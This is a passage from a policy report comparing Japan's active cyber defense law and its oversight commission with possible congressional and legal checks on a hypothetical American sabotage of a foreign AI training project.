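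Officers may act without the approval if there is no time to get it, for example when an attack is already disrupting an important computer. They must then promptly notify the commission, which checks whether they acted properly and can recommend changes. Officers must also tell the server's administrator what they did, unless this would hinder the defense or they cannot find the administrator.

The commission must tell parliament how many requests it received and approved, and how often officers acted first and notified it later. It must also publish a summary of its work. If the published figures include both requests and approvals, outsiders can see how often it refuses. No comparable figures exist for American findings.

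Japan's law would not allow the sabotage in the invented case. A training run is not a cyberattack, so the commission would have no grounds to approve the request. The government's legal argument for entering foreign computers would not help either. It relies partly on the doctrine of necessity, which lets a state break a rule if that is the only way to protect an essential interest from grave and imminent danger. The breach also must not seriously harm another state's essential interests. A model still 30 days from completion would be hard to call an imminent danger, and the rival might well consider the project an essential interest.

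山口 (2025), a researcher at Japan's National Institute for Defense Studies, warned in *「能動的サイバー防御」導入と国際法上の評価* that states with a broad view of sovereignty could regard even Japan's narrower operations as violations. 山口 thought Japan could still justify them, and recommended testing the tools in advance to confine their effects and publishing some information about the reasons for an operation. An American agency that wanted to hide its role could follow only the first recommendation.

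It is too early to know whether the commission will be a real obstacle. The commission has existed only since April 1, 2026, and most of the government's new power to collect communications data will not take effect until November 2027, according to Recorded Future's *Japan Adopts Proactive Cyber Defense Strategy* (2026). Until then, the commission will have to judge requests without much of the evidence the law was meant to provide.

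Some supporters also want more than the narrow wording suggests. TV Asahi's *「能動的サイバー防御」きょう開始 警察や自衛隊 攻撃サーバー侵入し無害化措置* (2026) reported that one senior official described the program as going on the offensive and compared it to the ability to strike enemy bases. An expert witness at the parliamentary hearings, writing in Sasakawa Peace Foundation's *Active Cyber Defense Bill Clears Lower House* (2025), likened it to the American doctrine of constantly engaging hostile hackers and suggested that flooding attackers' systems with traffic might sometimes be justified. The commission will have to decide how much the law permits.

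### Stronger checks for the United States

A similar commission for American sabotage would address the biggest gap in the invented case by requiring someone outside the operation to find the evidence convincing. Five people with security clearances could hear from the analysts and decide within a few days, and the case allows 30. The risk of leaks would rise slightly, but many more than five people would already know of the plan.

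The constitutional objection is harder to answer. Presidents have claimed the right to withhold even notice of some covert actions, and they would resist giving outsiders a veto. The United States does accept independent control over some intelligence work. Japan's Cabinet Secretariat lists the US Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act among the laws under which specialized bodies oversee the use of communications data. But such oversight is easier to defend when it protects Americans' privacy. A body that could only advise the president would avoid the constitutional problem, though the president could ignore its advice.

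Of the proposals made before NSPM-13, Brecher's presumption that a cyberattack needs a finding would help most, because it would close the Cyber Command route. The president would have to sign a finding, and at least the Gang of Eight would normally be told before the attack. Brecher had an executive order in mind, but an order could not override section 394, so Congress would have to amend the section.

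Chesney's main rule would add nothing here, because the secretary of defense already has to approve this operation. Chesney's "Gang of Twelve" would add the committees' chief lawyers to the eight leaders. The lawyers would help with the dispute over section 394, but they could not tell the leaders whether the model was likely to do what the analysts feared. To judge that, the leaders would also need an AI researcher with a security clearance and no part in the operation.

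The gaps in the invented case suggest two further changes, though neither is a published proposal. Congress could require presidential approval for any attack on a foreign AI project, whatever the expected damage, which would end the argument over the NSPM-13 threshold. It could also require a short written assessment before approval, covering the evidence about the project, the analysts' disagreements and how the other government might misread the attack. The members of Congress who received notice would get the same document.

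These changes would probably cause a delay of a few days. Their main weakness is that a president determined to attack could ask for a favorable assessment and get one. Requiring analysts to record their disagreements will not help if they already avoid controversial subjects, as Representative Jim Himes says they do.
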